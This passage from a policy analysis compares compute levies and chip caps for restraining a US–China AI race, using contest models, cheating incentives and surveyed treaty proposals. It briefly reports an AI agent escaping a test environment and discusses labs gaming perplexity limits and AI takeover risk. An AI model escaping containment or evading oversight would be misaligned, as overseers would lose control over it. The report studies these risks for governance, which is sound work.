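The levy has an advantage over a cap only when the two states differ. If they were identical, capping each at 5 million chips would have the same effect as the 100 percent levy and would be simpler.

In a race between the states in the table, the first spends $178 billion for a 77 percent chance at $1 trillion, which leaves it $592 billion ahead on average. A ban that turned the outcome into a coin toss would be worth $500 billion to it, so it would prefer to race. More generally, Corchón shows that the stronger side does better in the contest than under such a ban if its stake is more than about 2.4 times the other's. Any equal cap that binds both states would also make the outcome a coin toss, and the first state would still have to pay for its chips.

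A cap would need to be unequal for both states to sign it, with something like ten chips for one to every three for the other. Each government would then have an interest in exaggerating how much it cares about winning, and the weaker one would have to sign a treaty that ranks it second. Under a percentage levy, neither has to declare how much it cares about winning or accept a ratio on paper.

In *Can Negotiating a Uniform Carbon Price Help to Internalize the Global Warming Externality?* (2014), the climate economist Martin Weitzman similarly argues that countries will find it easier to agree on one minimum carbon price than on a separate quota for each. Each country wants its own quota to be as large as possible, and only altruism would lead it to accept a smaller one. But it has a reason to want a higher common price, because that price also binds every other country.

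In the carbon example from the start of the report, a country acting alone would spend $40 to save itself $10. Suppose there are ten identical countries, and a rise in the common price makes each cut one more tonne. Each spends $40 and avoids $100 of damage, $10 for each of the ten tonnes. Each country would back further rises until the last tonne cost $100 to cut, which is the efficient price. Weitzman calls this a "countervailing force" against self-interest.

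In a later paper, *Internalizing the Climate Externality*, Weitzman considers whether a cap could work the same way. Countries might first agree on a formula for sharing out permits and then bargain over a single worldwide total. He thinks they would get stuck on the formula, because even equal percentage cuts would start an argument about the baseline. He takes the 1997 Kyoto Protocol as evidence, since the United States never ratified it and Canada and Japan eventually dropped out. An AI baseline would probably be harder to settle, because compute is growing several-fold a year and a government that expected a percentage cut would have a strong reason to build quickly beforehand.

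Weitzman's countervailing force also works between rivals, and may be stronger there. One of ten countries gets only a tenth of the benefit when another cuts a tonne of emissions, but a state whose only serious rival cuts back gets all the relief. With the linear formula, two identical states would each propose the corrective levy, *ψ*/(1 − *ψ*), out of self-interest. In the contest model, both would want a higher levy, as long as they kept the revenue. With a 100 percent levy, the states in the table would save $89 billion and $27 billion on chips, with the same chances of winning.

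Other parts of the argument transfer less well:

- One price is much simpler than 190 quotas, but only a little simpler than two. Between Washington and Beijing, Weitzman's point about the cost of bargaining loses most of its force, though the awkwardness of a published ratio remains.
- Weitzman imagines a world assembly that sets the price by majority vote, weighted by population. Two states have no majority, so the lower of their two preferred rates is the most they can agree on. If one has a *ψ* of 0.8 and the other 0.2, they settle at 25 percent when the first wanted 400.
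- Weitzman counts it as a strength that each country keeps its own revenue. That works for carbon because firms decide how much coal to burn, and they feel the price whoever gets the money. It could work for AI while private companies are buying the chips. It stops working if a government wants the lead badly enough to hand the money back to them.

Weitzman admits that his case has no "airtight logic" and that any such treaty needs serious enforcement. The penalty he discusses is a tariff on countries that don't comply. That might deter a country tempted to save money on carbon, but it seems a weak threat to a state that expects to win a decisive lead by leaving the treaty.

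### When dearer compute makes AI safer

A levy on compute also makes safety work more expensive, because researchers need chips to test and correct models. Two states could therefore slow down together and end up with more dangerous AI. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) study this with a contest model in which each player buys compute and splits it between performance and safety. A player's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. If either player causes a disaster, neither wins the prize and both are harmed.

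Their result depends on three numbers:

- *α* (alpha) is the payoff to safety compute. If a player uses 1 percent more compute for safety, its odds of avoiding a disaster rise by *α* percent.
- *β* (beta) is the payoff to performance compute. If a player uses 1 percent more compute for performance, performance rises by *β* percent.
- *θ* (theta) is how much harder safety gets as models improve. If performance rises by 1 percent, the same safety compute gives odds that are *θ* percent lower.

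When the players are identical, more expensive compute raises the probability of a safe outcome if and only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. If both players halve all their compute, the smaller safety budget lowers the odds of avoiding disaster by a factor of 2 to the power *α*. Performance also drops, which makes safety easier and raises the odds by a factor of 2 to the power *θβ*. The odds therefore rise overall when *θβ* is greater than *α*.

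In the paper's illustrative case, *α* and *β* are both 0.5, so safety and performance each grow with the square root of compute, and the dividing line is *θ* = 1. If *θ* is 2, halving all compute multiplies a player's odds of avoiding disaster by 1.41, which raises a 50 percent chance to 59 percent. If *θ* is 0.5, it multiplies those odds by 0.84, which lowers a 50 percent chance to 46 percent. In the full model the players also change how they split their compute, so these figures show only the direction of the effect.

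Nobody knows *θ* for frontier models. Jensen and colleagues think a serious trade-off between safety and performance is probably the more likely case, but that alone doesn't put *θ* above the threshold. They also cite an experiment in which helpful and harmless behaviour improved at similar rates as language models grew, as a possible case where cheaper compute would improve safety. A levy helps if stronger models are much harder to control, as many people who want a slowdown believe, but makes things worse if safety methods improve with scale at least as fast as the danger grows.

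Officials could try to remove the unwanted effect by exempting safety research from the levy, but they would have to distinguish it from other uses of the same chips. More safety compute may also reduce risk less than slowing down would. In Gan's model, making every lab use 25 percent of its compute for safety instead of 5 percent lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 54 percent, a much smaller reduction than a common rule on speed achieves.

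The model by Jensen and colleagues has limits that matter for states. The size of the prize doesn't depend on how good the winning AI is, and performance has value only as a way to win. No player can enter or leave the race, so the model can't represent a levy driving out a weaker competitor or keeping out a new one. Compute is the only input. The equations are too hard to solve by hand, so the paper tests each claim by computer at many chosen values, which is good evidence but not a proof.

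### Who has to feel it, and how high it has to go

All of this assumes that both states pay. If only one of two equal states faces the 100 percent levy in the $1 trillion contest, that state cuts from 10 million chips to 4.4 million, while its rival cuts only to 8.9 million. Total compute falls by a third, but the paying state's chance of winning falls from one in two to one in three. The same happens if both states sign and the rival quietly refunds the levy to its own developers.

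The payer would lose even more if data centres moved abroad to avoid the tax, as Faivre and Cen warn they might. Gan finds that when one lab slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way. Uneven prices can also be bad for safety. When Jensen and colleagues make compute cheaper for only one player, safety at first gets worse unless *θ* is quite low, but improves again when the discount is so large that the other player can hardly compete.

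A harder objection is that the stake may have no limit. If a government believes that losing the race means losing the country, *V* is in effect infinite, and in the formula no levy reduces its purchases. But a state with an infinite stake would already be spending everything it could raise on compute, so a levy would still reduce the number of chips it could buy. With $150 billion, it could buy 6 million chips at $25,000 each but only 3 million at $50,000. A levy fails against a state with a very large stake and money in reserve, because that state will pay more to finish a programme it thinks it must have. No government has yet behaved as if the stake were infinite, since all of them still spend most of their money on other things, but that could change if one came to believe it was about to lose.

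A finite stake can still call for an enormous levy. To hold each of two equal states to *x* chips, the levy must satisfy

1 + *t* = *V*/(4*cx*)

so the price of a chip, levy included, has to rise in proportion to the stake. Holding each state to 2 million chips takes a levy of 400 percent if the stake is $1 trillion, 900 percent if it is $2 trillion and 4,900 percent if it is $10 trillion. A cap of 2 million needs no estimate of the stake, whereas officials who set a levy with the wrong *V* miss their target by the same proportion.

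A 4,900 percent levy on a $25,000 chip is $1,225,000, so a state would save that much by hiding one chip from the collector. A cap that held both states to 2 million chips would create the same temptation, because one more $25,000 chip would still be worth $1.25 million to each.

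## The case for caps, and why a cap rewards secrecy

People who favour a cap argue that the danger comes from the number of chips in use and the size of the resulting models, not from the price of chips. Two states with 2 million chips each present the same hazard whether a chip costs $25,000 or $1 million. A cap lets officials write the permitted number of chips directly into the treaty.

A cap helps most against a state that wants a whole programme or nothing, like the state in the $100 billion example, which no levy below 900 percent could slow. A cap below the programme's size rules the programme out, however much the state would have paid.

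A cap also makes it easier to tell who has broken the agreement. Under a levy, a government can buy twice as many chips as before without breaking the rules, as long as it pays, even if the purchase frightens its rival. Under a cap the same purchase is a violation, and the rival can respond without first arguing about motives. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks supporters overstate this clarity. Each side would still have to trust the other's first declaration of what it owns, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, and the rules that sort one kind of computing from another. This objection is stronger against a limit on "capabilities research", which leaves much room for dispute, than against a limit on the number of chips in a known building.

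Supporters also say that mutual limits preserve each side's position in the race, but whether they do depends on the kind of limit. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts American AI compute at about nine times China's. If both countries cut their compute by half, the ratio stays at nine to one. If the same absolute limit binds both, the ratio falls to one to one, and the American chance of winning in the contest model drops from 90 percent to 50 percent. A cap on the size of a single training run falls in between. Both countries would have to stop at models of the same size, but the United States could still run about nine times as many copies. Parrack counts that as a separate advantage because the copies can work across the economy and, if needed, the military.

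### A ceiling on training

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed that a single international body should have the sole right to train the most advanced models. Everyone else would have to stop at a fixed number of FLOP, or floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that make up a training run. They suggested 10²⁴ and expected to lower the figure as algorithms improved. They chose to limit compute because AI needs it whatever the algorithm.

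The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, turned a similar ceiling into a full draft treaty in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sort training runs by size:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
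- A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval, and inspectors monitor it.
- Smaller runs need no permission.

The ceiling is low enough that nobody could train another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could go on using both models.

To enforce the ceiling, governments have to know where the chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Owners would move them to monitored sites, and officials would track new chips as they are produced. Outside those sites, nobody would be allowed to gather more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide (about $500,000 worth in 2025). An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running at full speed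 would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A small unmonitored group could therefore train a model that should have had approval, but it would struggle to train a banned one.

Scher and colleagues also want to ban some research, which they admit is normally a bad idea. The compute needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen about threefold a year. On that trend, developers could train a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 under the ceiling about 15 months after the original. The draft therefore prohibits work on better algorithms for general AI. Scher and colleagues expect enforcement to be feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work. An executive council, initially the United States and China, would run the agreement. Members could sanction violators and, as a last resort, disrupt their projects.

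They acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful AI and the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and create powers that an authoritarian government could misuse. It would also leave most chips in existence, so a country that left the agreement could quickly begin a large training run. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories instead, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them.

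### Declared compute and audited data centres

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario meant as a recommendation. In its main path, Plan A, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the two governments would build a joint system that tracks 98.5 percent of AI chips through audited data centres called "whitesites". The verification technology would take one or two years to develop. AI would then advance quickly in the early 2030s, until the governments paused development at models as capable as a human genius to do alignment research. After that they would deploy millions of these AIs.

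Plan A thus lets models improve for years under supervision, whereas the Institute's draft would stop them near the 2025 level. The AI Futures Project also worries about the chips that a slowdown frees up. If the agreement collapsed, both sides could immediately switch those chips to research and race faster than before. The group therefore proposed what it calls mutually assured compute destruction.

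In August 2026 the group turned to rules that the United States could adopt alone. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four:

- A temporary pause, during which companies use all their compute to run finished models for outside customers.
- Minimum shares, with at least 70 percent of compute for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that the company publishes. That leaves 5 percent for making models more capable.
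- A lag, under which companies may use AI for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier.
- A ceiling on risk, where outside assessors estimate how likely each company is to cause an existential catastrophe and the government holds that figure below, say, 1 percent a month.

The minimum shares don't limit the amount of capability research, so a company that doubles its chips can double that research and still obey the rule. But they suit a race for position, since rivals that devote the same share to research keep the same ratio between them. The risk ceiling comes closest to what the group cares about, but it depends most on judgement. In the group's illustration, a risk-based regime lowers the chance of an AI takeover from 75 percent to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China.

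The group estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, so it expects domestic rules to gain at most about a year. Its newest plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), is meant to gain that year. Companies would publish audited accounts of how they use their compute, then limit capability research to 15 percent of it, compared with 64 percent in the paper's sample account. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think this is probably not enough to prevent a takeover, and they want governments to use the year to arrange something more durable.

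### What the companies have offered

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI wants shared rules because, it says, it lost ground to competitors when it paused training of its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped a test environment. But the proposal does not set a first limit, name an inspector or specify a penalty.

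Altman and Brockman would measure progress by perplexity, a score of how badly a model predicts text, where lower is better. A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on FLOP because better algorithms do not loosen it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a perplexity limit would help but that developers could game it. For example, a lab could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so seem weaker than it was. Perplexity also misses improvements that developers make after the first stage of training, which are a growing part of the work.

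In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive argues for slowing AI development without stopping it (Amodei 2026). He calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes legislation with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. The government could block a training run or release that posed an unacceptable risk. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones.

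Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement, and still wants a longer wait. Amodei would also seek safety coordination with China while keeping the export controls on chips. Beijing may not see that as a mutual limit, since the US would still be restricting China's compute.

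None of these plans puts a price on compute. The Institute's draft involves money only through sanctions. Plan A might make chips slightly more expensive as a side effect. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* offers a guess of a few percent and notes that the price of a given amount of computing falls 30 percent a year, which would offset a 3 percent rise in about a month. The August options list "taxing/subsidizing" as a possible tool, but the group recommends minimum shares. IFP, a think tank, comes a little closer by suggesting that officials *incentivize* a shift of resources once automated research becomes dangerous, which could mean a charge or a subsidy.

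There are also two substitutes for a price. Amodei wants AI companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses this proposal in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Liability makes carelessness expensive, but only after the harm, and it is hard to imagine a court collecting damages from a government in a race. The publication rule for safety research looks more promising. A company that slipped capability work into its 25 percent quota would pay for the chips and share the results with all its competitors. That removes the reward for getting ahead, which a charge for harm would leave in place.

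### The value of a hidden chip

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) describes a way round almost any limit on what goes into AI research: do the forbidden work on compute that nobody monitors. The contest model shows how much that could be worth. Suppose two states with equal stakes each hold *x* chips under a cap, so that each has an even chance of winning. One of them secretly adds *h* more. Its chance rises by

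(*x* + *h*)/(2*x* + *h*) − 1/2 = *h*/(2(2*x* + *h*))

With *h* = 1, the gain is 2.4 percentage points when *x* = 10 and 16.7 points when *x* = 1. The table uses the earlier figures of a $1 trillion stake and $25,000 per chip, so a hidden stock of 1 million chips costs $25 billion.

| Cap on each state | Rise in the cheat's chance of winning | Value of that rise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million chips | 2.4 points | $24 billion |
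| 5 million chips | 4.5 points | $45 billion |
| 2 million chips | 10 points | $100 billion |
| 1 million chips | 16.7 points | $167 billion |

With no agreement, each state would buy 10 million chips, and the hidden stock would cost slightly more than it is worth. Under a cap of 1 million chips, the same hidden stock would be worth nearly seven times its cost. A tighter cap makes the world safer if both sides obey it, but it also makes the hidden stock more valuable.

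Plan A's figures illustrate this. Suppose the two countries split the tracked 98.5 percent of chips equally and, in the worst case, one of them controls the entire remaining 1.5 percent. If both countries put all their chips into the race, the untracked chips would raise that country's chance of winning by less than one percentage point. If the agreement let each country use only 5 percent of its tracked chips for capability research, the untracked chips would raise it by nearly 12 points.

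The weaker state gains more from cheating. With caps of 9 million and 1 million chips, a million hidden chips would raise the weaker state's chance of winning from 10 percent to 18, but the stronger state's only from 90 percent to 91. A cap that preserves the American lead would therefore give China more to gain from breaking it.

A levy that leads to the same quantity as a cap rewards hiding the first chip just as much. If the stakes are $1 trillion, the net gain from hiding that chip is $100,000 under either a 400 percent levy or a cap of 2 million chips.

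When a state wants more chips than the negotiators expected, its incentive to hide chips rises under a cap but not under a levy. Suppose a crisis doubles one state's stake to $2 trillion. Under the cap, the net gain from a hidden chip rises to $225,000, and the state has no legal way to get one. Under the levy, hiding a chip still saves only $100,000, because the state can buy the same chip openly. In the contest model, it would declare about 1.7 million extra chips and pay for them. The rival would see the purchase and could match it or ask for talks. Under the cap, both governments would report 2 million chips, whether or not one was cheating.

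A levy gives states less reason for secrecy than a cap does, because they can pay for extra chips and hold them openly, but this advantage is limited. Hiding chips has a benefit besides saving money, because a rival that doesn't know about them won't match them. A frightened state might welcome the chance to pay and declare its chips, but a state planning to win by surprise would still hide them.

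### Removing the gain

A hidden stock wins nothing if the rival finds it and answers in time. Suppose the rival does so with probability *p* and adds the same number of chips. The race is even again, and the cheat has wasted its $25 billion. Under a cap of 1 million chips, cheating pays only if

(1 − *p*) × $167 billion > $25 billion

so it stops paying once *p* passes 85 percent. If discovery also cost the cheat $100 billion, perhaps through sanctions, 53 percent would be enough. Under a cap of 5 million, 45 percent would do without any penalty. A tight cap needs either better detection than a loose one or harsher punishment, and the punishment has to be one that the other side expects to suffer. Whether inspectors could do that well depends on their methods and on how quickly a secret advance would matter.

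Even friendly audits can miss violations. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, warn that their basic auditing method is not robust enough for a slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's total compute, it is two-fifths of the 15 percent they would allow for capability research.

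Supporters of caps can also point out that a hidden project has to reach a useful size. A leading model needs thousands of chips working together, even though the contest formula gives some value to a single extra chip. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) implies that the frontier models of 2025 took between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. At full speed, a thousand hidden H100s would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and ten thousand would need about four months.

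That rules out a small band of conspirators more convincingly than it rules out a great power. At 2025 prices, ten thousand H100s cost roughly $300 million, which either government could easily afford. Hiding the building and its electricity supply would be harder. If the rival obeyed the Institute's ceiling, the secret training run would be a hundred times larger than any the rival could legally carry out.

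### Progress on permitted chips

Researchers can also improve AI without breaking a cap, by using the chips it allows to find better algorithms. Barnett, who also worked on the Institute's draft, studied how much a cap would hinder this research. He collected 36 innovations that the developers of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, used in the first stage of training. For each one he estimated, from the original research paper where possible, how many FLOP the experiments took and how much hardware they ran on. He then counted how many of the innovations would still have been possible under various caps.

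Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. A cap equal to the FLOP used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations in Barnett's study, and so would a cap of eight H100s. The transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. The Institute's draft would start to require approval at 250 times that amount.

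Some innovations need many chips for a short time. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training across machines, used almost no FLOP, but its experiments ran on the equivalent of about 50 H100s. The draft's limit of 16 chips outside monitored sites would have required those experiments to run where inspectors could observe them.

The "about half" figure is uncertain. Barnett counts only the experiments that researchers published, so the real totals were higher, perhaps much higher. But researchers short of chips would use them more carefully. The list leaves out closed labs' private innovations and everything that happens after the first stage of training. It also gives each innovation equal weight, so losing half of them could mean losing much more or much less than half of the progress.

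The FLOP used to develop a typical innovation also grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year in Barnett's data. If that continues, the median in 2028 will be around 10²⁴ FLOP, equal to the Institute's ceiling, and the median hardware used will be about 1,000 H100s. Barnett adds up all the experiments in a paper while the ceiling applies to each run, so the two figures are not quite comparable. Still, a cap might slow research noticeably in 2028, even though it would have done little in 2020.

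*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) describes a simple model in which the effect is much larger. The model tracks the time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete. In the model, better algorithms come from experiments, and experiments need compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. This result assumes that AI cannot speed up its own research without more chips, an assumption the paper calls contestable.

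The two findings conflict less than they seem to because they address different questions. Barnett examines which innovations a single developer could still reach under a cap, while the model describes how fast progress goes when the field's total compute grows more slowly. A cap on each run or each developer would let thousands of small experiments continue, while a cap on the total stock of chips would reduce their number. Anyone who wants a treaty to slow research should probably prefer the cap on the total.

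Better algorithms also help anyone who is hiding chips. If the compute needed for a given model keeps falling threefold a year, a secret project that needs 10,000 H100s today could manage with about 3,300 next year and 1,100 the year after. Inspectors would have to be able to detect smaller sites each year to give the same protection.

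## The case that the stakes must change before either instrument holds

Inspection would be easier if neither government had much to gain by cheating. In the contest model, both the levy needed to restrain two states and the reward for evading a cap grow with the security stake *V*. The table assumes two equal states, chips at $25,000 and a target of 2 million chips each. As before, the cheating state hides 1 million chips, which cost $25 billion, and gains nothing if its rival discovers and matches them.

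| Security stake | Levy needed to reach the target | Value of the hidden chips under a cap at the target | Chance of discovery that makes hiding pointless |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | 4,900% | $1 trillion | 97.5% |
| $1 trillion | 400% | $100 billion | 75% |
| $500 billion | 150% | $50 billion | 50% |
| $250 billion | 25% | $25 billion | 0% |

If the stakes were below $200 billion, neither state would buy 2 million chips, even without a levy. Some writers therefore think changing what governments believe they would win or lose matters more than choosing between a levy and a cap.

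### A race the winner may lose

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the belief of people who want to race that superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly every mental task) would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival has reason to attack the project before it is finished. The builders could also lose control of a system strong enough to defeat a great power, or keep control and leave the few people in charge able to overthrow their own government.

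Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states prefer mutual restraint to a race, and that each would race only if it expected the other to. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, but here it is better only if the rival races. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

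On those numbers, a state needs very little trust in its rival to hold back. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Holding back is better when *q* is above 1/9, so even poor verification might be enough. But if mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, *q* would have to be above 1/2.

They also describe a state that races anyway. In their example, American officials think there is a 10 percent chance that their own superintelligence would escape control. If they hold back, they see a 20 percent chance that China builds one, and they consider Chinese domination at least as bad as a catastrophe. They build because 10 percent is less than 20, and an agreement would have to bring the chance of China building one below 10 percent to change their minds.

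### How bad the catastrophe has to be

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates when a moratorium on superintelligence serves each state's own interest. In the model, a leading state and a trailing one each choose to race or pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, a figure from expert surveys. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Both states lose *C* in a catastrophe.

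Suppose the states are evenly matched and *W* is 1, so the loser gets nothing. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win and an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that races alone wins about 82 percent of the time when there is little uncertainty about the technology, and its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). This is below 0.5 when *C* is above 1.6, so a mutual pause is then stable. Pausing while the rival races is worthwhile only if *C* is above 8.9.

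The formulas in the paper give the following ranges of *C* for an even match, and for a leader that would win 90 percent of the time if both made the same choice:

| Stable outcome | Even match | 90 percent leader |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.0 |
| Leader pauses, follower races | Does not occur | 1.0 to 3.7 |
| Both race or both pause, depending on trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
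| Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.7 |

The leader gives up little by pausing, so the follower is harder to persuade. In the contest model, the American lead of nine to one in compute implies a 90 percent chance of winning. By these figures, China would join a pause only if it thought a catastrophe was at least 3.7 times as bad as a safe win is good.

A smaller prize makes a pause easier. With *W* at 0.7, the limits for an even match fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty about the technology instead lowers the original limits to 0.8 and 2.2.

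When *W* is 1, domination by the rival is zero on the scale, so *C* measures how much worse a catastrophe is than domination. *C* can therefore fall short of 1.6 even if the catastrophe is human extinction. Officials who think catastrophe and domination equally bad, like the Americans in Katzke and Futerman's example, have a *C* of 0 and race.

The model probably makes a moratorium look better than it would be. When both states pause, one of them still wins, with the same probability as in a race but without the danger. That is more like a slow, safe race than a ban under which nobody gets the prize. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that states move only once in their model and that it leaves out differences in states' beliefs about *C*. They think the perceived cost is rising and cite expert warnings, new safety institutes and polls, although public polls are weak evidence of what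 officials would give up.

### Slowing down over time

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that can adjust their speed continuously. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate *β*.

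Whether the firms slow down depends on how the risk compares with the growth they would give up:

- Slowing to the pace of safety together costs each firm (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) in profit growth. If the risk is lower than that, they cannot sustain permanent restraint.
- Slowing while the rival races costs (1 − *g*)*α*. If the risk is higher than that, a firm gains by slowing for a while even on its own, so a permanent race is not stable.
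- Between those two levels, both racing and restraint are stable, and each firm does what it expects the other to do.

With *g* at 0.5, *α* at 2 and *β* at 1, the two risk levels are 0.5 and 1. The two profit rates are the closest thing here to the stake. Halving both rates also halves both levels, so the firms slow down at a lower risk. Stronger rivalry, meaning a higher *β*, lowers only the first level. Joint restraint then becomes possible at a lower risk, but the risk at which a firm slows down alone stays the same.

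Secrecy makes restraint harder. If firms see each other's progress only when a model is released, a cheat can build a lead before the other firm responds. Restraint can survive slower inspections when the technology is riskier. For the same values, with a discount rate of 3 and a constant risk, the formula for the longest tolerable delay gives about seven times as long at a risk of 0.9 as at 0.6.

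Fudenberg and Koh think their results about firms might also apply to the United States and China. In their restrained equilibrium, however, the leader eventually slows down and lets the follower catch up. Profit-maximizing firms may accept that, but an American president seems very unlikely to announce such a policy.

### Half the prize, and the fear of second place

Neither state in the contest model can call off the race, so a danger matters only if it changes the gap between first and second place. Suppose a safe win is worth $1 trillion and second place is worth nothing. Each state buys 10 million chips. Now suppose whichever state wins has a 50 percent chance of losing control of its AI and ruining both. As in the Suicide Region, the ruin cancels out because it is the same for both states whoever wins. The stake falls to a 50 percent chance of $1 trillion, or $500 billion, and each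 state buys 5 million chips.

The result changes if second place is worse than nothing. Suppose that domination by the rival would cost the state $1 trillion. Without any danger, the stake is then $2 trillion and each state buys 20 million chips. With the danger, it depends on what officials believe about a rival's victory:

| Belief | Stake | Chips bought by each state |
|---|---|---|
| The rival dominates only if it keeps control of its AI | $1 trillion | 10 million |
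| The rival dominates before it loses control | $1.5 trillion | 15 million |
| The rival dominates only if it keeps control, but has a 75 percent chance of losing it, and a catastrophe costs the state $5 trillion | $2 trillion | 20 million |

Under the first belief, effort halves, but only to the level of a state that sees no danger and does not fear coming second. Under the second, it falls by a quarter. Under the third, it doesn't fall at all, and a worse catastrophe would raise effort above 20 million chips. Each government can easily think the other is more careless, so more fear of AI might even speed up the race.

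Halving the stake also has little effect on a state that wants a whole programme or nothing. If its stake drops from $1 trillion to $500 billion, it still builds a $100 billion programme at any levy below 400 percent, compared with 900 percent before the drop.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the danger was a reason to race, because a country with a healthy lead could use some of it to work on safety. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that his argument assumes China would not attack first and Washington would use its lead that way. They favour joint safety research, which would give whichever country finishes first a better chance of controlling its AI. In the third row of the table, such research would help by convincing each state that the other was no more careless than itself.

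But safer AI also makes the prize more attractive. If research cut the danger in the first example from 50 percent to 10 percent, the stake would rise from $500 billion to $900 billion, and the levy needed to hold each state to 2 million chips from 150 to 350 percent. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, has a similar worry about measures that make racing less risky for the United States. These measures could push China towards a deal by worsening its position without one, but they could also give Washington less reason to agree. Marsh is unsure which effect is larger.

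### Restraint through threats

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states deter each other from racing. They argue that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance, so each would threaten to sabotage any project that seemed about to do so. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the idea in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

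A believable threat to stop a rival's project reduces the value of trying to win. If each state expected a 60 percent chance that the other would stop its project, the expected value of a $1 trillion stake would fall to $400 billion. A 100 percent levy would then hold each state to 2 million chips, and hiding a million more would no longer be worthwhile once the chance of discovery passed 37.5 percent.

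*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the paper that introduced the Suicide Region, contrasts this kind of race with a nuclear standoff. Suppose a first strike succeeds with probability *π* and costs *I*, and a failed one brings retaliation that does damage *D*. Striking pays only if the prize is larger than

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*

With *π* at 10 percent, *I* at $10 billion and *D* at $100 billion, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds $1 trillion. If *D* doubles, the threshold rises to $1.9 trillion, so more destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive. In the AI race, more danger doesn't make waiting any safer, because the state that waits shares in any disaster. If states could sabotage a rival's project before it was finished, that would restore something like retaliation.

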